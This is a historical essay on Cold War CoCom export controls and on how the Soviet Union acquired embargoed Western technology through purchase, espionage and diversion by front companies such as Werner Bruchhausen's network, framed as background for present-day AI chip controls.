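# How the Soviet Union obtained embargoed Western technology, how it was caught, and what this suggests for AI chip controls

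## What was the embargo, and why did the Soviet Union try to get round it?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the body in which the United States and its allies agreed what not to sell to the Soviet Union and other communist countries during the Cold War. It took shape in late 1949, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 and lasted until 1994. Its members withheld weapons, nuclear materials and a long list of civilian goods with military uses. They argued a great deal, mostly about the civilian goods. Soviet industry badly wanted many of these, and the Soviet state ran large programmes to get them by purchase, theft and smuggling. The United States now restricts exports of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and these are being smuggled too.

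### A committee without a treaty

CoCom was based on a gentlemen's agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, doubted that the founders had ever put their understanding in writing. Members had no legal duty to attend meetings or obey the committee's decisions. The committee worked in secret because some European governments might have had to leave if their parliaments and newspapers had started discussing the embargo openly.

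American money held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped forbidden goods east. It never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

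CoCom was separate from NATO, although most of its members were also in NATO. Weiss, who had run the Nixon administration's review of computer exports, mistakenly calls it the "Coordinating Committee of NATO" in *Duping the Soviets*. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) lists fifteen members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Greece, Turkey and Japan. Japan was never in NATO. Iceland and Spain were in NATO but not on the list, though Spain joined CoCom soon afterwards. Governments also treated the two bodies as separate. In 1962 the United States took a proposed ban on selling oil pipe to the Soviet Union to NATO because it knew that Britain would block it in CoCom. In 1973 the Defense Department suggested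 giving CoCom a formal tie to NATO, but the State Department thought the idea impractical, as Johnson told President Nixon in *Study of the COCOM System* (1973).

### Lists, exceptions and vetoes

CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Most of the committee's work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. The list had three tiers. Members agreed not to sell items in the first and most sensitive tier without the committee's permission. They could sell items in the second up to a set quantity, and items in the third freely if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

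*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) lists three criteria, any one of which could put a dual-use item on the embargo list. The item was mainly used to develop or make arms, it contained unique know-how that would directly help a military programme, or the communist countries lacked it, needed it for military production and were unlikely to produce it themselves soon. The third criterion depended on what Soviet industry lacked, so the list had to change as that industry caught up. According to one reconstruction reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment, the list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by mid-1958 and stood at 149 in 1976.

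A company that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception. It applied to its own government, which took the case to Paris if it favoured the sale. Delegates there met every week, had 18 days to answer, and had to agree unanimously. They approved nearly every request, turning down 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, most of it for computers.

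About half the requests for exceptions came from the United States, which also pressed hardest for a strict embargo. This was probably because American firms led the world in computers and so had the most listed goods to sell, though allies called it hypocrisy. A panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, later looked for signs that Washington used the exceptions process to help its own exporters, and reported in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that it had found none.

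Unanimity suited a body that could not compel anyone, but it let a single member block a sale that all the others thought harmless, or keep an item on the list after the rest had stopped believing in the control. The National Academies panel thought that governments that no longer believed in a control would claim to support it but enforce it loosely.

CoCom had no police and no penalties for members. Its secretariat in Paris had about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Each government licensed its own exporters and decided whether to prosecute them under its own law. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short description of the system from the early 1980s, said that perhaps the system's greatest limitation was that it depended entirely on self-reporting. Exporters had to tell their governments about a sale, and governments had to bring it to the committee.

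Wrubel recounts a case from 1976 that shows what happened when a government stayed silent. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused because the presses might help Soviet aircraft production, then changed its mind on learning that France already supplied similar machines, and asked CoCom for an exception. French firms had sold the Soviet Union such presses without asking CoCom, but France would not admit it. The committee therefore had no official evidence that the Soviet Union could get the machines elsewhere. It refused the American request, and Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the order.

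### The neutral countries

Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Ireland stayed outside CoCom. Sweden and Switzerland mattered most, because both had advanced industries and could make many of the goods that members refused to sell. They could also buy goods from members and pass them on.

The committee had no authority over neutral countries, so the United States used its position as a supplier to put pressure on Sweden and Switzerland. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), which draws on archives in several countries, describes how American officials delayed or blocked shipments of essential materials until both governments gave way. In June 1951 Sweden unofficially promised not to re-export American strategic goods to the East and to avoid selling its own where possible. The next month Switzerland agreed orally to limit many strategic exports to an "essential" level. Both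 continued to describe their policies as independent. Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union and had to be more careful, quietly helped to stop re-exports of Western goods but kept selling the Soviets Finnish-made tankers and copper.

These arrangements made the embargo possible but did not close the gap. As late as the mid-1980s, according to the National Academies panel, the agreements with European neutrals covered selected goods from CoCom countries and in most cases left out the neutrals' own products. The United States also claimed the right to control American goods after their first sale abroad, so a French company needed Washington's permission to resell an American machine. No other member did this, and several allies regarded it as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Many foreign firms seem to have ignored the requirement.

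### Buying a product and learning to make it

The Bucy Report, written by an advisory panel to the US Defense Department, argued that export controls should concentrate on know-how, because a country that learns to make computers can keep producing and improving them, while a computer it buys will be obsolete in a few years. According to Wrubel's summary, the panel gave priority to detailed instructions for design and manufacture, to "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing, and to products that came with sophisticated information about their operation.

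European officials had doubts, because many of their governments had legal power over exports of equipment but not of knowledge, and because they did not think anyone could cleanly separate the two. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reached a similar view for different reasons. It concluded in 1985 that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting the know-how behind them, because Soviet engineers copied designs from samples and Soviet factories put imported equipment straight into use.

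Both positions are partly right, as integrated circuits show. To copy a chip, engineers must trace its connections (hundreds of thousands of them in the more advanced chips of the 1980s), understand how they fit together, and master the processing steps that produce it. A stolen sample helps with the first two tasks, but the third requires furnaces, lithography machines, testers, and people who can run them. A chip tester counts as a product at customs, but it also gives a country that cannot build one part of the ability to make chips.

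The Soviet Union lacked this kind of ability. Its pure science and rocketry were strong, but according to Weiss, its managers struggled to turn laboratory results into products, its quality control was poor and its plants were badly organised. The Office of the Secretary of Defense likewise judged that the Soviet weakness was in designing, testing and integrating advanced systems, not in basic research. It blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West.

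For a long time Soviet weapons designers relied on simple designs that labour-intensive factories could produce and soldiers could maintain with little training. That approach stopped being enough as weapons came to depend on electronics. The Pentagon put the Soviet lag in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, and said most Soviet integrated circuits were derived from Western originals. One Soviet microprocessor was a modified Intel 8080A that kept the equivalent of the American part number. These estimates came from American officials who were arguing for tighter controls. But Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics, so the weakness was real even if its size is uncertain.

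### Détente and the computer decision of 1974

In the early 1970s, some of what Soviet industry needed became easier to get legally. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger wanted to ease the rivalry with Moscow, and trade was part of this policy, known as détente. Kissinger hoped that trade would gradually draw the Soviet economy into the world economy and make relations steadier. The two governments set up joint commissions on subjects including computers and nuclear energy, and from 1972 Soviet specialists toured American companies and laboratories.

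Weiss, who watched this from inside the government and disliked it, describes how senior people from the Soviet computer and electronics industry got visas to visit a small maker of liquid-crystal watches on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American semiconductor and computer firm to the trip, which was legal and left the Defense Department no time to object. In 1973 Soviet negotiators offered to buy 50 Lockheed transport aircraft if the company, then short of money, would build and equip a modern "aircraft city" in the Soviet Union. They made Boeing a similar offer and, in Weiss's account, played the two firms against each other to get technical data.

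The allies were also selling chip technology to the Eastern bloc. Samuels, in *Export of Integrated Circuit Technology to Eastern Europe*, reported to Nixon in 1972 on British and French proposals to supply it to Poland and an American proposal to supply it to Romania. By 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment thought a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland had probably already helped Soviet chipmaking. In Washington, the Defense Department wanted a campaign to strengthen CoCom, while State and Commerce wanted to cut the embargo list to what was strictly necessary so that the allies would keep cooperating. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 222* (June 1973) recorded Nixon's decision to keep supporting the system in its existing form.

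Computers needed their own policy, and late that year Nixon ordered the review that Weiss ran. The reviewers reasoned that the Soviets, who were short of foreign currency, would spend what they had on the most powerful computers they could get. Those were also the most dangerous to sell, because large computers did the calculations for nuclear weapons design and codebreaking. The commercial gain seemed small compared with the risk. Nixon accepted the review's recommendations on 14 March 1974.

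The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) tightly restricted exports of the largest computers but did not ban them, although Weiss later wrote that it did. It raised the processor speed limit for a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Above that limit, officials were to review each sale separately and allow it only for "demonstrably peaceful applications".

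Sales below the ceiling also carried demanding conditions. Under the White House's terms, CoCom approval would follow automatically after 28 days, but the buyer had to sign a promise of peaceful use and grant access to the computer. The seller had to visit every month (every quarter for smaller machines) to check that nobody had moved the computer or changed its purpose.

The memorandum was stricter about know-how. It continued the restrictions on the means to design, develop and produce computers, memories and electronic components, with narrow exceptions. For example, a Western firm could teach a communist factory to make the mechanism of a tape drive, but not the magnetic heads or the tape. In a December 1976 letter, included in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), the White House economic official William Gorog told the CIA's director that the policy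 had shut off exports of chipmaking equipment and computer manufacturing know-how, and that he now worried about Soviet efforts to get them covertly. The White House was more flexible about finished machines. Two months earlier it had approved the sale of an American computer to China, although the terms fell short of the memorandum's safeguards.

Weiss argued that the 1974 decision left the Soviets to design their own computers and use espionage to fill the gaps. The decision surely gave them a stronger reason to steal, but it can't have started the effort, because by his own account Moscow had reorganised its scientific espionage in 1970, when détente was just beginning. Buying legally became harder again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, when the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

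### Three channels

Western technology reached the Soviet Union in three ways. The first was legal. The Soviet Union bought goods that were either licensed for export or not controlled, and it drew on open literature, scientific conferences and academic exchanges. Much of the useful material was public. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 Western documents that Soviet collectors gathered each year were unclassified.

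The second channel was espionage, in which intelligence officers and the agents they recruited stole secret documents or hardware. The third was illegal trade, in which a buyer obtained controlled goods commercially and sent them to a forbidden destination. The buyer either exported them without a licence or named an acceptable customer and then re-exported them, often through several countries. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* calls this channel diversion and includes smuggling in it.

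The channels overlapped. On a legal tour of Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples from the floor. Intelligence officers worked under cover in trade missions and dealt with smugglers. Goods could also move from one channel to another when the rules changed. Before 1980 the Soviet Union openly bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. Western governments then restricted the sales, but Soviet buyers kept acquiring silicon through diverters.

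## How did Moscow decide what to acquire, and who collected it?

Much of the theft, and some of the buying, started when a Soviet weapons designer wanted to know how a Western engineer had solved a problem. According to a 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the main public account of the system, Soviet officials compared every major project with the best Western equivalent before approving it, and repeated the comparison as the design progressed. A designer who didn't know what the Americans had built could hardly pass these reviews.

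### From a request to an annual report

The designer's bureau sent its request to the Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, a small and powerful group that included the ministers responsible for aircraft, ships, missiles, electronics and nuclear weapons. The VPK's main job was to keep weapons projects on schedule in an economy that often delivered late, and foreign equipment and documents helped. Requests came from twelve industries: the nine whose ministers sat on the commission, plus chemicals, electrical equipment and petroleum.

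The VPK turned the requests it approved into requirements. For each one, it described the item, gave it a priority code, set a spending limit and named the collector. It often named the firm that had the item, and sometimes an employee. In the mid-1970s, the Ministry of the Radio Industry wanted documentation on three models of the IBM 370 computer, nothing older than 1974, and the VPK gave the job to the KGB. A few years later, the VPK offered up to 170,000 rubles for parts and documents for the computer memory of a cruise missile. Three ministries wanted these, and the requirement carried the top priority code, A-I, which was for technology that might solve a problem in a future weapon.

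The VPK could choose among the KGB, the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), the East European intelligence services and four civilian bodies: the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences, and two state committees, one for Science and Technology and one for Foreign Economic Relations. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the State Committee for Science and Technology arranged scientific agreements with Western governments, rationed foreign currency for legal purchases, and asked the intelligence services to secretly obtain what it couldn't get openly.

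The same committee processed what all the collectors brought home. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) describes the committee's Technical Center as the clearing house for the documents and samples, and for the ministries' reports on what they had done with this material.

Each year the ministries evaluated what they had received, and the VPK combined their evaluations into a report with totals for documents, samples, requirements met and rubles saved. It sent the report to the head of the Soviet government and the Central Committee of the Communist Party, with copies to the collectors' headquarters. Reporting these totals probably gave collectors a reason to acquire things that were easy to count.

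In testimony printed in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), an émigré engineer using the assumed name Joseph Arkov described his work with foreign technology in the Soviet Union. Part of his job was to read American technical journals and government publications, which a team of linguists translated promptly. In a later post, his supervisors gave him Japanese television components and told him to copy them. Arkov thought copying brought limited results because the Soviets lacked manufacturing equipment, and said the authorities cared more about using Western machines in Soviet factories.

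The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) mostly requested single items that engineers could study. In a separate programme, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought production equipment in bulk, often illegally. Some products were on both programmes' lists.

### The Xincom memory tester

One of these was a machine for testing computer memory chips, made by the American company Fairchild and sold under the name Xincom. A chip factory needs testers to find faulty chips and learn which production step is going wrong. In the early 1980s the Soviet Ministry of the Electronics Industry asked for a sample Xincom tester and its documentation.

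The VPK gave the request the code B-I, for items that would greatly reduce the time and cost of producing new weapons, and assigned it to both the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB. It budgeted up to 4.5 million rubles, or about $12.6 million at the exchange rate the Office of the Secretary of Defense used for such purchases. This was more than 26 times the budget for the cruise missile memory, probably because the electronics ministry wanted to buy many testers for its production lines as well as copy one.

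The collectors got a tester, and Soviet engineers used its design concepts to develop their own version. According to the Pentagon, this saved several hundred man-years of work. Engineers could also use the original to help them copy Western chips.

The Pentagon did not disclose how the tester reached the Soviet Union, but smugglers were moving Xincom machines east at about this time. *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*, an online collection of documents about a West German smuggler, includes the Senate investigator Fred Asselin's account of how Bruchhausen's network shipped them out of California labelled "electricals". Customs agents learned that one had gone to the Hungarian firm Tungsram and three to a buyer in East Germany. Neither the Pentagon nor Asselin connects these four machines with the Soviet copy.

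### How much they collected

By the early 1980s the VPK was issuing 3,000 to 5,000 requirements a year, including old ones it had amended or approved again. Its fund for meeting them was about half a billion rubles a year, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense valued at $1.4 billion. That was the most collectors could spend, and they may have spent much less, since they met only about a third of the requirements in any year. The VPK offered more than 1.25 million rubles for an American Mark 46 torpedo, and more than 50,000 each for a radio from a U-2 spy plane and for documents on the space shuttle's control system.

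Collectors brought back 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and roughly 100,000 documents a year. About half of the requirements they met were for the electronics and communications industries. Most of the documents were unclassified, so the total overstates how many secrets the West was losing, although 10 to 20 percent of the unclassified ones were under company, export or other restrictions. The intelligence services probably supplied about 10,000 classified documents a year.

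Only a small share of those classified papers came from Soviet operations inside the United States. Yet about 60 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials valued most originated there. The Soviets must therefore have obtained much American technology in other countries, and the Pentagon pointed to the overseas subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies that helped make American weapons.

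### Who did the collecting

Directorate T, the KGB's headquarters unit for scientific and technical intelligence, probably had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Most of those abroad, known as Line X, had scientific training, and they typically posed as science attachés or trade officials. They also often served as "acceptance engineers", inspectors whom the Soviet side placed in Western factories, usually for a year or longer, to check goods it had ordered. There they could steal production data and look for people to recruit. The largest Line X groups were probably in Bonn, Cologne, London, New York, Tokyo and Vienna.

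The GRU had about 1,500 officers outside the Soviet Union. It had no separate corps of scientific specialists, so all its officers abroad gathered technology alongside their other work. The KGB's Line X officers worked only on technology, so the GRU's advantage in numbers was smaller than it looks. Even so, the GRU probably met between two and ten times as many requirements as the KGB for five of the defence ministries. The gap was widest in communications equipment and was about five to one in missiles and space vehicles.

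The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought GRU officers did better because they took more risks and knew better what they were looking for. Most had a technical education and years in a military speciality. They also had a wider choice of cover jobs that brought them near technology, including posts with the airline Aeroflot and the merchant fleet.

Both services passed requirements on to their East European counterparts. The East German, Polish and Hungarian services were among the most successful, and Moscow rewarded their governments with economic concessions. East Europeans seemed less threatening than Soviets and could travel more freely in some countries, including the United States. According to CIA analysts cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Moscow also wanted several suppliers so that no defence ministry would depend on a single channel.

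The civilian collectors worked more openly. The Ministry of Foreign Trade accounted for about 15 percent of all fulfilled requirements, specialising in communications products and equipment for making chips. Its offices abroad also gave cover to hundreds of KGB and GRU officers. The Academy of Sciences and the two state committees together accounted for about 20 percent, mostly through scientific and business contacts.

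The KGB, the GRU and their East European partners met 60 to 70 percent of the fulfilled requirements. Among the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most important to military research, the intelligence services were involved in about 90 percent, and the share of the Academy and the state committees fell to about 5 percent.

Access explains much of this difference. About 70 percent of the most valued items were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise controlled by Western governments, so visiting professors couldn't get them just by asking. The VPK gave the hardest targets, such as defence contractors, mainly to the intelligence services, so the 90 percent figure reflects this division of work as well as the spies' skill. The figure also covers a small group of items. Soviet officials rated only 5 to 10 percent of the roughly 3,500 requirements fulfilled between 1976 and 1980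 as most significant, or 175 to 350 over five years.

Intelligence officers did not have to steal all of the most valued items. If about 30 percent of those items were under no government control, and the civilian bodies obtained only 10 percent of the total on their own, then intelligence services helped obtain at least two-thirds of the uncontrolled ones.

### Conferences, databases and visiting scientists

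Professional conferences supplied some of this material. The VPK programme identified at least 35 conferences, on subjects from lasers to marine technology, as possible sources. The GRU brought back improved circuit designs for satellite radars from the International Radar Conference, and the KGB found ideas for fibre-optic communications at a conference on integrated optics. Soviet officials ranked some of this information among the most significant they received for military projects.

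Much of the work was reading published material. The historian Christopher Andrew thought the KGB probably spent more time on newspapers than on running agents. *Molehunt* (Andrew, 1987) describes how an officer in Washington might start the day with the defence coverage in the daily papers, then turn to *Aviation Week* and the trade press. *How the Secrets Moved East*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that a French official who studied the KGB papers Vladimir Vetrov had passed to France found it absurd that Soviet spies were getting their information largely from open sources.

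Databases made collection faster because a collector could search the abstracts and then order the documents. From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, papers from NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source for Soviet aerospace engineers. These papers covered the space shuttle's airframe, materials, computers and engines. A US Commerce Department service held unclassified documents on the design and testing of the F-15 fighter and the Sidewinder missile. The Office of the Secretary of Defense considered keeping sensitive papers out of public databases or restricting them to defence contractors, but admitted that this might also slow American research.

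Soviet visitors could ask questions that the documents didn't answer. According to Weiss, about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. McMahon, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that the intelligence services also told genuine scientists before their trips what information to seek, and expected them to judge which Western colleagues might make good agents.

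Academic exchanges were lopsided. The Soviet participants in one programme for graduate students and young faculty were about 35 on average, and generally held the equivalent of an American doctorate and had eight years' experience in their field. Arkov told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that ordinary students like him never got to go. The Americans who went to the Soviet Union mostly studied the humanities and social sciences. According to the CIA, reviewers in the early 1980s found more than a third of the 50 proposals in one such exchange completely unacceptable because they might give away technology.

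The number of American universities that Soviet collectors were instructed to target rose from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the VPK wanted mostly applied engineering from them. It is harder to show what individual visitors took home. The Pentagon found that the universities that interested the VPK most were roughly the ones that received the most Soviet-bloc scientists in relevant fields, but it had little evidence that specific scientists were working to VPK orders. Good scientists would have wanted to visit the best laboratories even without such orders. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a Soviet visitor, S. A. Gubin, took classes from a US Navy consultant on fuel-air explosives, and that Soviet work on such weapons then increased. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that the classes caused the increase.

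Some visitors and hosts gave away information without being recruited. One East European intelligence service invited American professors to teach so that it could identify possible recruits. A defector from the service told the CIA that it had recruited several, but that it rarely had to recruit American scientists because they talked so much.

### Bell and Harper

Classified weapons designs were harder to get this way, so the services needed people inside the companies. William Bell, a radar engineer, had worked at Hughes Aircraft in California for about 30 years. By the late 1970s he was divorced, bankrupt and in debt to the tax authorities. One of his sons had died, and Hughes had moved him to what he called a quiet back room. A Polish neighbour, Marian Zacharski, started playing tennis with him every day and became his closest friend.

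Zacharski was the West Coast manager of Polamco, a Polish state-owned company in Chicago that sold machinery. Bell, by then a prisoner, described his recruitment to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Zacharski first asked him for help finding customers and paid him $4,000 for very little work. He then talked about a consulting job for Bell after he retired. To impress him, Bell showed him a sample of his work, a document classified Secret, and Zacharski took it home to read. When the apartments in their building went up for sale, Zacharski brought envelopes of cash that covered Bell's down payment and taxes, and Bell signed a receipt.

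After that, Zacharski gave him a film camera that could photograph documents one frame at a time and sent him to meet Polish intelligence officers in Austria. They showed him photographs of his wife and young stepson, which he took as a threat. On later trips to Austria and Switzerland, he carried film of secret documents with several feet of home movie spliced to each end, in case anyone inspected it.

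The Poles gave Bell long lists of documents they wanted, some with the identification numbers that Hughes and other American firms used internally. This matches the Pentagon's later description of VPK requirements, which named companies and sometimes individuals. But Bell could not get many of the items, and he said that most of what he delivered was material he happened to have that nobody had asked for. His handlers suggested that he find a job at DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, where he would have had access to more of what they wanted.

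FBI agents had been watching Zacharski, but according to Bell they only saw him commit traffic offences. Bell confessed when they questioned him in 1981. He told the senators that American aerospace firms got each other's secrets in much the same way, by raising the prospect of a job with engineers and asking for samples of their work. As a convicted spy, Bell had a reason to make his conduct sound normal. But the method did depend on him finding nothing strange in the first requests, and he said that for at least a year and a half he thought Polamco was an American company.

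James Harper, an electronics engineer in California, also worked for Polish intelligence, from 1971 to 1981. He got his documents through his girlfriend, later his wife, who had access to missile defence contracts at a company called Systems Control. He supplied dozens of documents on possible American missile defences and on ways of basing intercontinental missiles. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said the documents gave the Soviets a unique look at weapons the United States might build. The VPK wanted material of this kind, since it budgeted more than 200,000 rubles for selected research papers on American missile defence.

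The two cases support the Pentagon's view that East European services may have done better than the Soviets against important defence targets in the United States. But American investigators solved both cases, and the Soviet agents who escaped notice may have been different. In Western Europe the KGB ran agents directly. One of them, Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft maker Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, worked for it from 1967 to 1984 and passed on information about the Tornado combat aircraft.

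### Where the figures came from

The Office of the Secretary of Defense said only that the United States and its allies had obtained the information directly. Weiss later wrote that Vetrov, whose KGB job was to evaluate what Directorate T collected, had supplied lists of the collecting organisations and summaries of their goals, achievements and failures. So many of the totals in the white paper are probably Soviet figures, but the numbers of KGB and GRU officers are Western estimates.

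People at each stage had reasons to make the programme look big. The Pentagon warned that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate the savings from foreign technology because this made them look important, although it still considered the figures conservative. Collectors wanted credit from the VPK. In Washington, the white paper appeared during a long feud between Pentagon officials such as Richard Perle, who wanted tighter export controls, and a Commerce Department that worried about lost trade. *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons* (Grier, 1985) reported the feud and a congressional source's warning that the dollar values might be far too high.

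The CIA also seems to have taken part in the campaign. On the day of publication Robert Gates, its deputy director for intelligence, sent copies of the paper to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, and to a Senate aide. In the covering notes, collected in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates 1985), he remarked that the paper did not identify the organisation that had prepared it, but that the graphics and style might look familiar. Weiss had a personal stake, because he had been warning about a Soviet master plan since the early 1970s and had met with little interest.

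The money figures are the weakest. The Pentagon valued a ruble at about $2.80 for VPK spending on Western goods and at about $1.60 for savings in Soviet research. Using two rates can be justified, but it makes the totals easy to misread. Grier reported that Western technology saved the Soviet Union 500 million rubles, or $1.4 billion, a year, but the white paper gave this as the size of the purchasing fund. The counts of documents and equipment are probably more reliable, because the State Committee for Science and Technology had the actual papers and machines to count. A ministry could claim almost any saving by guessing how long a project would have taken without help.

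## How did front companies and neutral states carry embargoed equipment east?

Soviet engineers could learn how a Western firm checked its memory chips from one stolen tester, but a factory that made chips for missiles and radars needed rows of testers, furnaces and other machines. The Soviet Union bought these in quantity, legally where it could and through smugglers otherwise. The Office of the Secretary of Defense called this a second programme, comparable in scope to the VPK's and apparently run separately. It was less structured, but Soviet officials watched it just as closely because it used so much scarce foreign currency.

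### Equipping the chip factories

In one year in the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon that chips are made from, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which give the silicon the right electrical properties. They also got three circuit testers and ten mask aligners, which position circuit patterns on the silicon. The next year they obtained another 24 crystal pullers and 64 furnaces, along with machines for making the patterns. Most of this equipment probably went straight into production, since engineers would have needed only a few machines of each type to study how they worked.

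The Soviet Union was building factories for military microelectronics and needed machines for them. By the mid-1980s it had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, covering every stage from preparing the silicon to testing the finished chip. The Pentagon thought this equipment was largely responsible for the recent advances in Soviet chipmaking.

The text of the white paper attributes all the equipment to dishonest traders, smuggling and intelligence operations, but the note to its chart says that the total includes equipment the West did not control. The number of smuggled machines must therefore be lower than the total, though it's unclear by how much. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981) also assumed that the Soviets had bought enough to set up production lines for integrated circuits,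 but said that American intelligence had only limited information on how they used Western equipment.

Soviet buyers wanted finished chips as well. Trading companies in various countries bought American and Japanese circuits and shipped them east, perhaps as many as 100 million a year. The Pentagon thought illegal bulk buying probably far exceeded the VPK's purchases in value and might have totaled billions of dollars over two decades.

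### Intelligence officers in the trade ministry

The Main Engineering and Technical Administration of the Ministry of Foreign Trade, known as GITU, appears to have managed the illegal purchases. Its staff grew from about 12 in 1970 to about 70 in 1983, and a department under it had more than 100. KGB and GRU officers ran both offices and held most of the posts, working in separate groups that their own headquarters had organised. GITU also reportedly had some authority over all the ministry's technical trading organisations and its joint companies abroad.

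Intelligence officers did not plan and supervise every deal. Ordinary trade officials knew the equipment markets, often met Western salesmen and were good at spotting traders who might bend the rules. The GRU seems to have taken part in more diversions than the KGB, possibly only because more of its officers used trade jobs as cover. In 1983, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet citizens, many of whom had some connection with the Ministry of Foreign Trade.

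State trading organisations made the purchases. One of them, Elektronorgtekhnika, or Elorg, bought computers, electronic components and the equipment for testing them. These organisations also did plenty of legal business, so a Western trader had a good reason to visit their Moscow offices.

Soviet and East European governments also owned companies in the West. A CIA report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) counted more than 20 in the United States and more than 300 in Western Europe. Those registered in the United States could legally buy controlled equipment there and study it. They broke export law only if they tried to send the equipment or the technical data abroad without a licence.

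Soviet trade officers placed legal orders with small Western firms for several years, until the firms depended on the business. They then occasionally asked for something illegal, which the firms found hard to refuse.

### How a diversion worked

The Soviets often hired professional smugglers. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, some worked for a fixed fee and others for a commission, usually a percentage of the equipment's price. Some volunteered, and Soviet contacts found others. Before hiring a smuggler, the Soviets checked his contacts and his access to manufacturers, with varying thoroughness. Above all, they wanted someone who could deliver on time, at close to the agreed price and without trouble. The smuggler did not become an agent under intelligence discipline, and it made little difference to him whether he dealt with a trade official or a GRU officer.

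The best-documented of these traders is Werner Bruchhausen, a West German electronics engineer. His main company in California was CTC. Readers can follow an order from start to finish in the record of CTC's dealings that Fred Asselin prepared for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

On 9 August 1979, Techma, one of Bruchhausen's companies in Düsseldorf, had a contract with Elorg for a Fairchild Xincom memory tester, the machine that the Soviet electronics ministry had asked the VPK for. The price was $1.5 million, including insurance and freight to Moscow. The same day, Bruchhausen's Düsseldorf staff telexed Anatoli Maluta, his manager in Los Angeles, to order four more testers.

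Maluta then bought from the manufacturer through a front company. This step mattered most because a sale between American firms did not need an export licence. That August, the front company, Consolidated Protection Development Corporation, ordered eight Xincom testers from Fairchild for more than $1.3 million. Maluta said that he made perimeter security systems for air forces and nuclear plants, and that the work was too secret to let Fairchild's engineers visit. He signed a statement that any resale would comply with American rules.

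Fairchild was suspicious and held back delivery. But Maluta was a naturalised American who had served with the US Air Force and held a top secret clearance. A Fairchild sales manager asked the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency about him, and reported that neither saw any reason to refuse the sale. Fairchild's export manager still wrote to the Commerce Department for advice, and Maluta cancelled the order in March 1980, after investigators started asking questions. By then his companies had bought seven Xincom testers.

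Maluta told other suppliers different stories. He told Gasonics, which made high-pressure oxidation systems for chip factories, that its machines were going to a top-security installation at Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona that had no contracts with him. Later he said they were for plating car bumpers.

Maluta bought the Gasonics machines through one front company, Continental Technology Corporation, and exported them through another, Universal Digital Corporation, so that a supplier checking for exports by its customer would find nothing. His bookkeeper, Marsha Maynard, told investigators that she had to hide every document with Universal Digital's name on it when a supplier visited the office.

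False paperwork then got the goods past customs. Bruchhausen's agents made out two invoices, according to the ruling on his later appeal, *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Werner Bruchhausen, Defendant-appellant* (Canby, 1992). They sent one with the true value to Bruchhausen in Germany and the other, showing a tenth of that value, with the crates, because he thought officials were less likely to open a low-value shipment. Export declarations described computers and military radios as "electrical" or "meters".

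Some goods were undervalued even more. The two Gasonics machines, worth about $262,000, were declared as "furnaces" worth $3,445. A computerised drafting system made by California Computer Products, which cost $90,360, was declared as typesetting parts and tables worth about $4,100.

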